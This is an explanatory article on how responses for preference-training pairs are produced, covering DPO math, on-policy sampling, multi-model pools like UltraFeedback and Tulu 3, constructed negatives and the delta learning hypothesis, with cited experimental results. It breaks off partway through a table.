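# How the responses in preference pairs are generated: on-policy sampling, model mixtures and constructed negatives

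## Preference pairs and how models learn from them

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked better than the other. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs for preference training, a late stage of building a chat model. By then the model has been pre-trained on a very large body of text and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce given responses. Unlike SFT data, each pair includes an example of what to avoid as well as one of what to prefer. Pairs are also easier to collect, since people often find it simpler to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

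A language model answers a prompt such as "How do I get mould off my bathroom tiles?" one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. That number is tiny for any text of normal length, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability.

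The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a prompt. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of preference training. Engineers use it to measure how much the policy has changed. In each pair, the response marked better is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. The model that wrote a response is its generator.

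A preference pair contains only a comparison between two particular texts, so the policy can learn only from how they differ. This is why it matters how the texts were generated.

### From comparisons to rewards

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimize, most methods assume that every response has a hidden score, its reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams and chess players, links rewards to preferences. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

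$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 predict the same preferences as rewards of 1 and 0. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones therefore get the same prediction if the gap in reward is the same.

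One use of the pairs is to train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. Writing $y^+$ for the chosen and $y^-$ for the rejected response, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big],$$

which is small when the reward model scores chosen responses well above rejected ones. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and updates raise the expected score. A penalty with strength $\beta$ holds the policy near the reference model. On this route the policy never trains on the text of the pairs; their influence reaches it through the scores. Their source still matters, because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was trained on, and Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty.

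### Training the policy directly

The other use skips the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from a known result about the penalized objective just described. The policy that maximizes it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, however, and since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of rewards, it cancels. Putting the policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown optimum leaves a loss that needs only the pairs and two models:

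$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The policy's implicit reward for a response, written $\hat r(x,y)$, is $\beta$ times the difference $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is positive for a response that has become more probable since training began and negative for one that has become less so. The gradient, which fixes the direction of each training step, is

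$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}\Big].$$

The logarithm of the ratio at the end is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front weights this push by how wrong the implicit ranking still is. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. The weight shrinks towards zero as the policy shifts in favour of the chosen response, and grows towards one if it shifts in favour of the rejected one.

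"Wrong" here means wrong relative to the reference model. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give a small example with $\beta = 1$. The reference model assigns the rejected response a log-probability 3 higher than the chosen one, which makes it about twenty times as probable. After some training, the policy's gap has narrowed to 1. The policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability, but the weight has dropped to 0.119. Even with a reference model that had already been through preference training, the rejected response started out more probable in about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback (a public set of some 60,000 prompts with responses from many models). The example's high $\beta$ somewhat exaggerates the drop in weight. At 0.1, the top of the range that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe as common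 in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the same shift would leave the weight at 0.45, and it would take a larger shift to reduce the weight as much.

The chosen response can also become less likely during training despite the upward push on it, an effect called likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, and the same parameters determine the probability of both. If the chosen response falls from a log-probability of −40 to −45 while the rejected one falls from −42 to −60, the margin grows from 2 to 15 and the loss improves, even though both responses have become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this joint fall in a small open model, Pythia-410M. The fall may also continue with further training. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the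 chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three.

Pan and colleagues also derived where DPO ends up if training fully minimizes the loss. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses in the data and $\pi_l$ that of rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

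This holds even if the Bradley–Terry assumption is false of the raters. The policy moves towards any feature that is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether or not that feature reflects quality. Real pairs are seldom independent draws, so the result is a guide to the direction in which training moves the policy, not a prediction of the finished model.

### Generating, ranking and pairing

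A finished dataset shows a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, but not who or what wrote the responses, who or what ranked them, or how they were paired. People often confuse these three decisions, partly because the textbook case involves only the first two. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) describes the data in this case as the product of a prompt distribution, a response distribution and a preference distribution. Both responses come from one policy, and since two responses make only one pair, there is no pairing to decide.

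The standard DPO procedure also samples two responses from the reference model and has people label them. Rafailov and colleagues could not always follow it. Their summarization preferences compared summaries from a different, similarly trained model, and their dialogue data came from a model they could not identify. For dialogue, they first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the data.

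Later recipes combine the decisions in other ways. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset in which people ranked the responses. *Tulu 3* (2024) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) cover open models whose developers used a judge, a language model prompted to score responses. In *Just Say What You Want* (2024), the policy is instructed to write both good and bad responses. DeltaQwen, one of the methods that Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compare in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, uses only model size to decide which response is preferred.

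| Recipe | Who writes | Who ranks | Which responses form the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | Two different models out of 17 | Three to five people | The only two |
| *Tulu 3* | Four models from a pool | A judge | The highest-rated and a random lower-rated one |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | The model itself after SFT, several times | A judge | The highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring |
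| *Just Say What You Want* | The policy, under a "top-notch" and a low-score instruction | Nobody: the instruction decides | The only two |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters | Nobody: the larger model counts as better | The only two |

Pairing rules can also exclude prompts. For its helpfulness data, the LLM-jp-4 team kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.

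How the responses in a pair are ranked matters even when the texts stay the same. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) paired responses from two open chat models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and trained LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct on the same pairs under two rankings. They measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. When a reward model ranked the pairs, training raised the win rate from 14.15% to 20.01%. When Gemma's response always counted as better, training lowered it to 10.31%, although the two rankings disagreed on only about three pairs in ten. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the fixed ranking did slightly better, however (14.94 against 13.61), and a larger LLaMA-2 model trained on it still improved a little on AlpacaEval.

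Melikidze and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of pairing rules. They kept the prompts and a pool of 30 models fixed and varied the rule for selecting two responses. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The average was 0.506 before training. Random pairs added 0.046. Pairing the best response with the worst added 0.111, but a judge had to score all 30 responses to find them. A rule that tended to select two strong answers added only 0.023. Their own methods predict the rewards and select two responses that probably differ widely in quality before the judge sees any responses. One of these methods added 0.127 with only two responses judged per prompt.

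Preference pairs that work well for DPO may work poorly for training a reward model. DeltaQwen, which uses no judge, had the best DPO result, at 0.137. But a reward model trained on its pairs gained only 0.100 on a reward-model benchmark, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of text that two fixed models produce.

The way the gap is widened also matters. Pan and colleagues sorted responses to UltraFeedback prompts into five tiers of quality. When the rejected response was always the worst, raising the chosen one from low to best lifted the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, lowering the rejected one from high to worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5. The two sets of results are compatible if a model needs some gap to learn anything from a pair, but beyond that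 point benefits more from a better chosen response than from a worse rejected one.

### One prompt, three pairs

The question about the tiles can illustrate the main sources. Assume that the policy is a modest chat model fresh from SFT.

| Source | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the policy | Mix one part bleach with ten parts water, spray it on the mould, wait ten minutes, then scrub and rinse. Keep a window open. | Mix some bleach with water, spray it on the mould, then scrub and rinse. Keep a window open. |
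| A strong model against a weak one | **Bleach and fresh air will do it.** (1) Open a window and put on gloves. (2) Spray on one part bleach in ten parts water. (3) Wait ten minutes, scrub, rinse. To keep the mould away, run the fan after every shower. | Mould is bad for tiles. You can use bleach for the mould. Bleach is good for mould on tiles. |
| A good answer against a spoiled copy | Open a window, spray on one part bleach in ten parts water, wait ten minutes, scrub and rinse. Never add vinegar to the bleach. | Open a window, spray on one part bleach in ten parts water, wait ten minutes, scrub and rinse. Always add vinegar to the bleach. |

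The two samples from the policy form an on-policy pair. They share a tone, a structure and most of their words, and somebody had to read both to rank them. They differ in the dilution and the ten-minute wait, so a model could learn from them to give quantities and times. It could also learn a slight preference for longer answers. It cannot learn from this pair to mention gloves or the fan, because neither sample mentions them. Pan and colleagues make the general point that DPO provides no explicit signal towards good responses that appear in none of the pairs.

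The strong model's answer and the weak model's form a mixed-generator pair. If the strong model's answer is labelled better only because of which model wrote it, the pair is also source-labelled. The chosen response includes gloves, a dilution and advice on prevention. It also uses bold type and numbered steps and is about twice as long, and any of these would predict the label just as well. Features like these, which distinguish the chosen response without making it better, are shortcut features. Huang and Goyal found that training changed a model's answers on both relevant and irrelevant features, roughly in proportion to how much the training pairs differed on each.

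In the last pair, the rejected response is a constructed negative, made by changing one word. The change is serious because mixing vinegar and bleach produces toxic chlorine gas. Nobody needs to rank the two responses, because whoever made the change knows which one is worse. The texts are identical up to the changed word, so their log-probabilities up to that point cancel exactly in the DPO loss. The training signal comes entirely from "Never" versus "Always" and the few words that follow. The model could learn that bleach and vinegar should not be mixed, or only that "Never" is a better way to begin a last sentence than "Always". If the policy would not have recommended vinegar anyway, the pair trains it to avoid a mistake it doesn't make.

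## Sampling both responses from the model being trained

The policy can supply both responses in a pair, as in the first example about mouldy tiles. Developers sample several answers to the same prompt, rank them and train the policy to favour the higher-ranked ones. This makes the policy's better answers more common, using only answers it could already produce.

### What counts as on-policy

In reinforcement learning, on-policy learning means improving a policy with data that the same policy produced. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, apply the idea to preference pairs. Writing $\pi_{\theta_t}$ for the policy at training step $t$, a pair for the prompt $x$ is on-policy if

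$$y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x)$$

and off-policy otherwise. Whether training is online is a separate matter. It is online if developers collect responses and labels while training runs, and offline if they collect them all beforehand.

Responses sampled from the current weights meet the definition only until the next optimizer update, after which they come from an older model. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes responses from a checkpoint that is one round old. It also excludes responses from the SFT model, from which many developers sample once before DPO, and Guo and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves. Other papers use the term less strictly. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) samples once from the starting model and calls the responses on-policy. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026)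 counts iterative DPO, which generates a new batch of pairs after each round of training, as an on-policy method, but describes it in a footnote as only partially online.

The looser usage is reasonable if the policy has changed little since it wrote the responses. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how outdated the generator can be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of updates before they copied the latest weights to the generator. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the responses to general instructions.

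| Updates between copies | Accuracy on Math500 (%) | Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never copied | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| 5 | Not tested | 78.7 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 |

A generator ten updates old did almost as well as a current one, while one kept at the starting weights did much worse. The mathematics comparison does not fully isolate the effect of refreshing the generator, because the runs that did so also refreshed the reference model. The instruction runs kept the reference model fixed, but they lasted up to 1,500 updates on only 1,000 prompts, or about 48 passes. The policy therefore had far more time to move away from its starting point than in a typical DPO run of one or two passes.

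The number of updates since a checkpoint is also a poor measure of how outdated it is. A hundred updates caused no trouble in mathematics, but on the instruction task they amounted to three passes through the prompts, and training became unstable. Responses from a checkpoint one round old are effectively on-policy if the round was short. The same is true of responses from the SFT model, but only if the DPO run is brief.

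Other doubtful cases keep the same weights but change how tokens are sampled. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution over the next token. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so only $T = 1$ reproduces the policy exactly. If the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the less likely token is sampled 6% of the time at a temperature of 0.8 and 19% of the time at 1.5. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.9 and Xiao and colleagues at 0.8, both close enough to 1 to count as on-policy. At 1.5 the responses are substantially off-policy, since unlikely tokens appear about twice as often and each one influences the text that follows.

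If a developer draws 64 samples and keeps the best, each of the 64 is on-policy, but the best one is not a typical draw. A response can be chosen only if it is among the draws, so its probability of being the best of 64 is at most 64 times its probability under the policy, a difference of at most 4.2 in log-probability. A response written by another model has no such limit. Any ranking selects in this way, even with two samples, so it makes sense to apply the definition to the samples before anyone ranks them, in which case the best of 64 is on-policy.

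Responses sampled from the same model under a different system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) are off-policy unless training uses that system prompt too, because the system prompt is part of the input and changing the input changes the distribution of responses. Adding "Be brief" might make little difference, but an instruction to include errors can produce answers that the policy would almost never give without it. Some developers use such instructions to create rejected responses.

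### The sampling loop and where it came from

In each round, the generator samples $n$ responses to each prompt in a set, where $n$ ranges from two to several hundred. A person, a judge, a reward model or an answer-checking program then scores them. The developer pairs a chosen response with a rejected one, usually the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring, or a random correct answer and a random incorrect one. The developer then trains the policy on these pairs and copies its new weights to the generator for the next round.

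Developers must also decide whether to refresh the reference model. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses a version of the loop that samples new responses from the latest policy but defines every update relative to the original reference model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, answers were more likely to become very short and less accurate when the reference model stayed fixed. They attribute this to the starting model's short answers being correct more often than its long ones, so an unstable run could keep rewarding brevity until little reasoning was left.

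The policy's weights affect the loss both directly and through the responses sampled for the pairs. A full gradient would include both effects. Guo and colleagues leave out the second and treat the sampled responses and their labels as fixed data, so the ordinary DPO gradient applies.

The loop is older than DPO. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries from the current policy, earlier models and human writers, then trained a reward model on their choices. Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to recent versions of an assistant and choose between two replies, and updated their models about once a week. Meta's Llama 2 team (2023) also collected comparisons in weekly batches. They sampled the responses in each pair from two variants of the model at varying temperatures, so the pairs were close to on-policy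 but didn't meet the strict definition.

Human raters could not keep up with a policy that changes at every update, so Guo and colleagues used a larger model from the same family as the judge. At each step, the current policy generated two responses to each of 128 prompts, and the judge picked the better one. Judges often favour a response because of its position in the pair, so the team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

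*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to much longer outputs. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model to answer research questions by searching the web. Each output is a trajectory containing the model's reasoning, its searches, the search results and the final answer. The SFT model, which was also the starting point for DPO, generated several trajectories per task, and a judge scored them for logic, accuracy and overall quality. Pairing the two best with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. DPO on these pairs raised the score on GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, from 47.6 to 51.5. Zhou and colleagues correctly describe the training as offline, since they sampled only once, before DPO began. The search results in the trajectories came from the web, but the model generated everything else.

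### How often a prompt produces a pair

Where answers are simply right or wrong, a prompt produces a pair only if the samples include at least one of each. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, all $n$ samples are correct with probability $p^n$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. The probability of getting a usable pair is therefore

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

| Probability of a correct answer | 2 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
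|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a prompt that the policy gets right 95% of the time yields as many pairs as one it gets wrong 95% of the time. A mistake that occurs once in a thousand answers is as hard to find by sampling as an equally rare success.

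The average success rate over a set of prompts overstates how many of them will produce a pair. Lanchantin and colleagues' starting model solved about 34% of its test problems. If every training problem had a 34% chance of success, eight samples would produce a pair 96% of the time, and four would do so 80% of the time. But the team had to skip roughly half of the problems in each batch because the answers were all right or all wrong. The policy probably solved some problems nearly always and others almost never. For more than two samples, any spread in difficulty lowers the yield below the figure calculated from the average.

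Training can make this worse. In the same experiments, the policy's next-token distributions became much more concentrated as training on mathematics went on. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time, right or wrong, produces fewer sets of samples containing both correct and incorrect answers.

On prompts that the policy almost always fails, its own samples include plenty of rejected responses but rarely a correct one. Drawing more samples helps only to a point, since at a success rate of one in a thousand, it takes 693 samples to have an even chance of getting at least one correct answer. That answer may also be a lucky guess reached through wrong reasoning, which a program that checks only the final number would accept. A reward model can still rank two incorrect responses, but the chosen response is then incorrect too.

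One advantage of sampling again instead of reusing the first set of responses is that training on easier prompts may have raised the model's success rate on harder ones. If that rate stays near zero, however, the correct answer has to come from another model or a person.

### Ranking answers that resemble each other

Most chat prompts have no single correct answer, so two samples can nearly always form a pair, but it is hard to tell which response is better. Two samples from one policy often make the same points in the same order, and if they are nearly equal in quality, the label is close to random.

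Automatic labels often disagree with human preferences, even on ordinary data. Guo and colleagues compared two judges with humans on three tasks and found agreement between 69% and 73%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement might well be lower for two samples from one well-trained policy. A wrong label on two nearly equal answers does little damage, but the pair uses computation and the policy learns almost nothing from it.

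Drawing more samples per prompt makes the best and worst easier to tell apart. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution, two random samples differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, while the best and worst of five differ by 2.33. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in Bradley–Terry units, a rater would prefer the better response about 64% of the time at the average gap for two samples and about 76% at the average gap for five.

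This calculation assumes that the scores used to select the best and worst responses are accurate. Reward models make errors, and the highest-scoring of many samples is often one that the reward model overrates. Drawing more samples creates more chances for such errors.

### Why the worst sample makes a poor rejected response

Xiao and colleagues tested whether sampling more than five responses per prompt improves results further. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, paired the best with the worst and trained with DPO. They did this with four starting models from the Llama and Mistral families, two of them plain SFT models and two finished chat models.

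None of the four models improved steadily as the number of samples per prompt grew, and the decline was clearest in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 23.8 before training to 45.2 with 5 samples and 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400. Training loss was lower with more samples, so the policy was fitting the pairs better while learning less from them that was generally useful.

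To find out whether the chosen or the rejected response was responsible, the team computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards for each prompt. They then selected seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to $\mu + 2\sigma$, $\mu + \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu - \sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$. These make 21 possible pairs, and training each of the four models on each kind of pair gave 84 policies. The main experiment used 200 samples per prompt, and a smaller one with Llama-3-8B-Instruct used 400. The results below come from the smaller experiment and always use the best sample as the chosen response.

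| Position of the rejected response | Length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 |

Replacing the worst response with one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the rejected response, while keeping the chosen response the same, added seven points. When the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one, the policy had little to learn from the pair, and the training loss barely fell in the equivalent run with 200 samples.

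Xiao and colleagues emphasize $\mu - 2\sigma$, but $\mu - \sigma$ and $\mu$ score within a point of it. Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of 1 to 1.5 points on the same benchmark, so the difference could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the rejected response should be clearly worse than the chosen one without being an extreme case.

Xiao and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in a set of random draws, to explain why the worst sample works poorly as the rejected response. For large $n$, the expected gap between the best and worst reward is roughly $2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As the gap grows, the term $\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is instead the sigmoid function, flattens out. They argue that this weakens the learning signal and leads the policy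 to overfit to outliers.

One weakness of this argument is that the DPO loss doesn't include the reward model's scores. It depends on the policy's implicit rewards, which start at zero for every pair, however far apart the scores are. The experiments support only the claim that the policy quickly learns to separate extreme pairs. It may learn this quickly because the worst of several hundred answers is often broken, for example because it repeats itself or ignores the question. The policy seldom produces such answers, so learning to avoid them would do little to improve its usual ones.

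Based on this finding, Xiao and colleagues proposed choosing the best of all $n$ samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. With this rule, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but for normally distributed rewards it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rule's success is further evidence that the rejected response's exact position in the reward distribution matters little.

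### What repeated sampling costs

Only two of the $n$ responses usually reach the training step, so drawing more of them increases the computation for generating and scoring but not for training. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the full procedure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 19.8 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations). Generating pairs for every prompt but training on only 30% of them took about 10.8, so generating and scoring took roughly 7 exaFLOPs and training 13. If the procedure drew two samples per prompt, as the paper's description of online DPO implies, drawing 200 would make generating and scoring take about fifty times as much computation as training.

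The gain from the extra sampling can be small. Xiao and colleagues' recipe scored 49.1 on AlpacaEval with 400 samples per prompt, compared with 45.2 in their own run with five. Meng and colleagues (2024) had already reported 48.2 for the same starting model with five samples and the usual rule of pairing the best response with the worst.

Sampling throughout training also causes delays. *Humanline* (2025) describes online training as often slow and unstable because it constantly needs new responses and labels. Refreshing the generator less often reduces the delays. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the generator can then answer all the prompts for the next several updates in parallel instead of waiting for new weights after each one.

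Agents that use outside services also incur fees. Before settling on DPO, Zhou and colleagues tried online reinforcement learning with their research agent. Fifty steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They list the equivalent fees for their offline method as zero, although sampling the trajectories for the DPO pairs must have involved searches too. A fixed set of pairs requires those searches only once.

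Sampling for fewer prompts also reduces computation. Zhang and colleagues group similar prompts together and generate pairs for a few prompts from each group. They then sample more from groups in which the policy tends to give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, occasionally returning to groups they have seldom tried. Using 30% of the prompts in each round, the Llama model averaged 42.8 on nine benchmarks and required 6.0 exaFLOPs, compared with 42.4 and 19.8 exaFLOPs for the full procedure. Using a random 30% required about as much computation as using the selected prompts, but the model averaged only 39.3.

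## Drawing responses from several models

Developers can use other models to generate answers that the policy could not produce itself. Using several models also makes the responses more varied, since models differ in their knowledge and in the mistakes they make. Developers can also reuse one fixed set of responses to train any number of policies, as many have done with UltraFeedback.

In a ranked pool, many models answer the prompts and a judge scores their responses to decide which are better. In source-labelled pairs, the stronger of two models always supplies the chosen response.

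### Ranked pools

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assembled 17 models, from GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama 2 down to small models such as Alpaca-7B. They drew four at random to answer each of 63,967 prompts. They added a randomly selected principle, such as honesty, to the system prompt so that the same model would behave differently from one prompt to the next. GPT-4 then scored all four responses to a prompt together, from 1 to 5 on each of instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained its scores.

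The pool deliberately includes strong and weak models from the same family. If one family always wrote the best answers, a model trained on the pairs could learn to favor that family's style instead of quality. With several sizes of Llama 2 in the pool, similar styles appear in both good and bad responses. Drawing models at random also helps. If every model is equally likely to be drawn, any two given models answer the same prompt only 4.4% of the time, or on about 2,800 prompts, so no single contrast between two models dominates the data. Neither measure removes habits that strong models have in common. If they generally write longer answers than weak ones, length will still predict the label.

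The draw also means that GPT-4, the strongest model in the pool, answers only about 24% of the prompts. For the rest, the chosen response comes from a weaker model, which may be weaker than the policy if the policy is recent.

*Tulu 3* ran into this problem. It replaced some of the pool's models with newer ones, added stronger ones and used GPT-4o for scoring. Its best mix of data beat UltraFeedback by an average of 1.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than it. The mixes also differed in their prompts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the responses. But *Tulu 3* also kept the prompts of three public datasets, including UltraFeedback, and regenerated the responses and labels with its own procedure,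 and the new versions did better than the originals.

Forming more pairs from the old responses did not help. Four responses make six pairs, so the team could expand UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without generating anything. Average performance stayed about the same, and scores on some benchmarks fell slightly. The choice of judge also made little difference. When five judges scored the same responses to 10,000 prompts, the trained models' averages ranged from 56.6 to 57.3.

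The policy can also be a member of the pool. *Tulu 3* calls a pair on-policy if one response comes from the SFT model and the other from a different model, though by the stricter definition such a pair is off-policy. The team generated 19,444 of these pairs, and 96,911 in which other models wrote both responses. They compared three datasets built on the same prompts: one without responses from the policy, one with a policy response in every pair, and a combination in which each model supplied an equal share. Including the policy's responses improved average performance over the dataset that had none.

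A likely reason is that when the policy's response loses, the pair contains both a mistake the policy actually makes and a better answer. But the experiment had no dataset in which the policy wrote both responses, so it doesn't show whether a mixture is better than sampling from the policy alone.

### Letting the source decide the label

Judging a large pool of responses is expensive. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of scoring the Tulu 3 data with GPT-4o at about $10,000. Labelling pairs by which model wrote each response costs nothing. In Intel's public dataset orca_dpo_pairs, for example, the stronger model's answer is always the chosen one.

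Labeling the stronger model's response as preferred is a mistake whenever the weaker model writes the better answer, and how often this happens depends on the two models. Geng and colleagues paired responses from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and always preferred the larger model's. GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, agreed 80.5% of the time. They trained one policy on the size-based labels and another on GPT-4o's. The first averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks and the second 62.9, so the wrong labels did no visible harm. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse mainly on AlpacaEval, where its answers were about 200 characters longer, which the benchmark's length correction penalizes.

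Source labels did worse on AlpacaEval in Huang and Goyal's pairs, where Gemma's responses were labeled as better than Mistral's. A reward model also disagreed with those labels more often, though the two studies used different judges and policies. Two sizes of one model family may also be a safer choice than two unrelated models, because their styles are more alike and ability accounts for more of the difference between them.

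### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues claim that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, even if both are worse than what the policy already writes. They call this difference the delta.

To state this exactly, let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, by whatever measure a developer wants to improve. The delta learning hypothesis is that there are naturally occurring pairs, with $\mu(x,y^+) > \mu(x,y^-)$, that meet two conditions:

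1. The quality of the chosen response is no higher than the policy's current ability, so SFT on it harms the policy or at best does not help.
2. Preference training on the pair improves the policy beyond $\mu(x,y^+)$.

The hypothesis asserts only that such pairs exist. It does not imply that every difference in quality is useful.

Geng and colleagues got the idea from a trial with old data. They removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of anonymous models. The best remaining model was rated 1091. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated 1176, and measured its average score on eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen responses cut the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while using DPO instead, on the full pairs, raised it to 64.5. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 57.8 at the start, 54.0 after SFT and 59.0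 after DPO. A model with a lower rating can still write the better answer to a particular prompt, so some of the chosen responses may have been better than Llama's own.

The next experiment removed this doubt by defining quality as the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote all the training responses and was instructed to include an exact number of sections, which a program checked. The same model was then trained with SFT or DPO.

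| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
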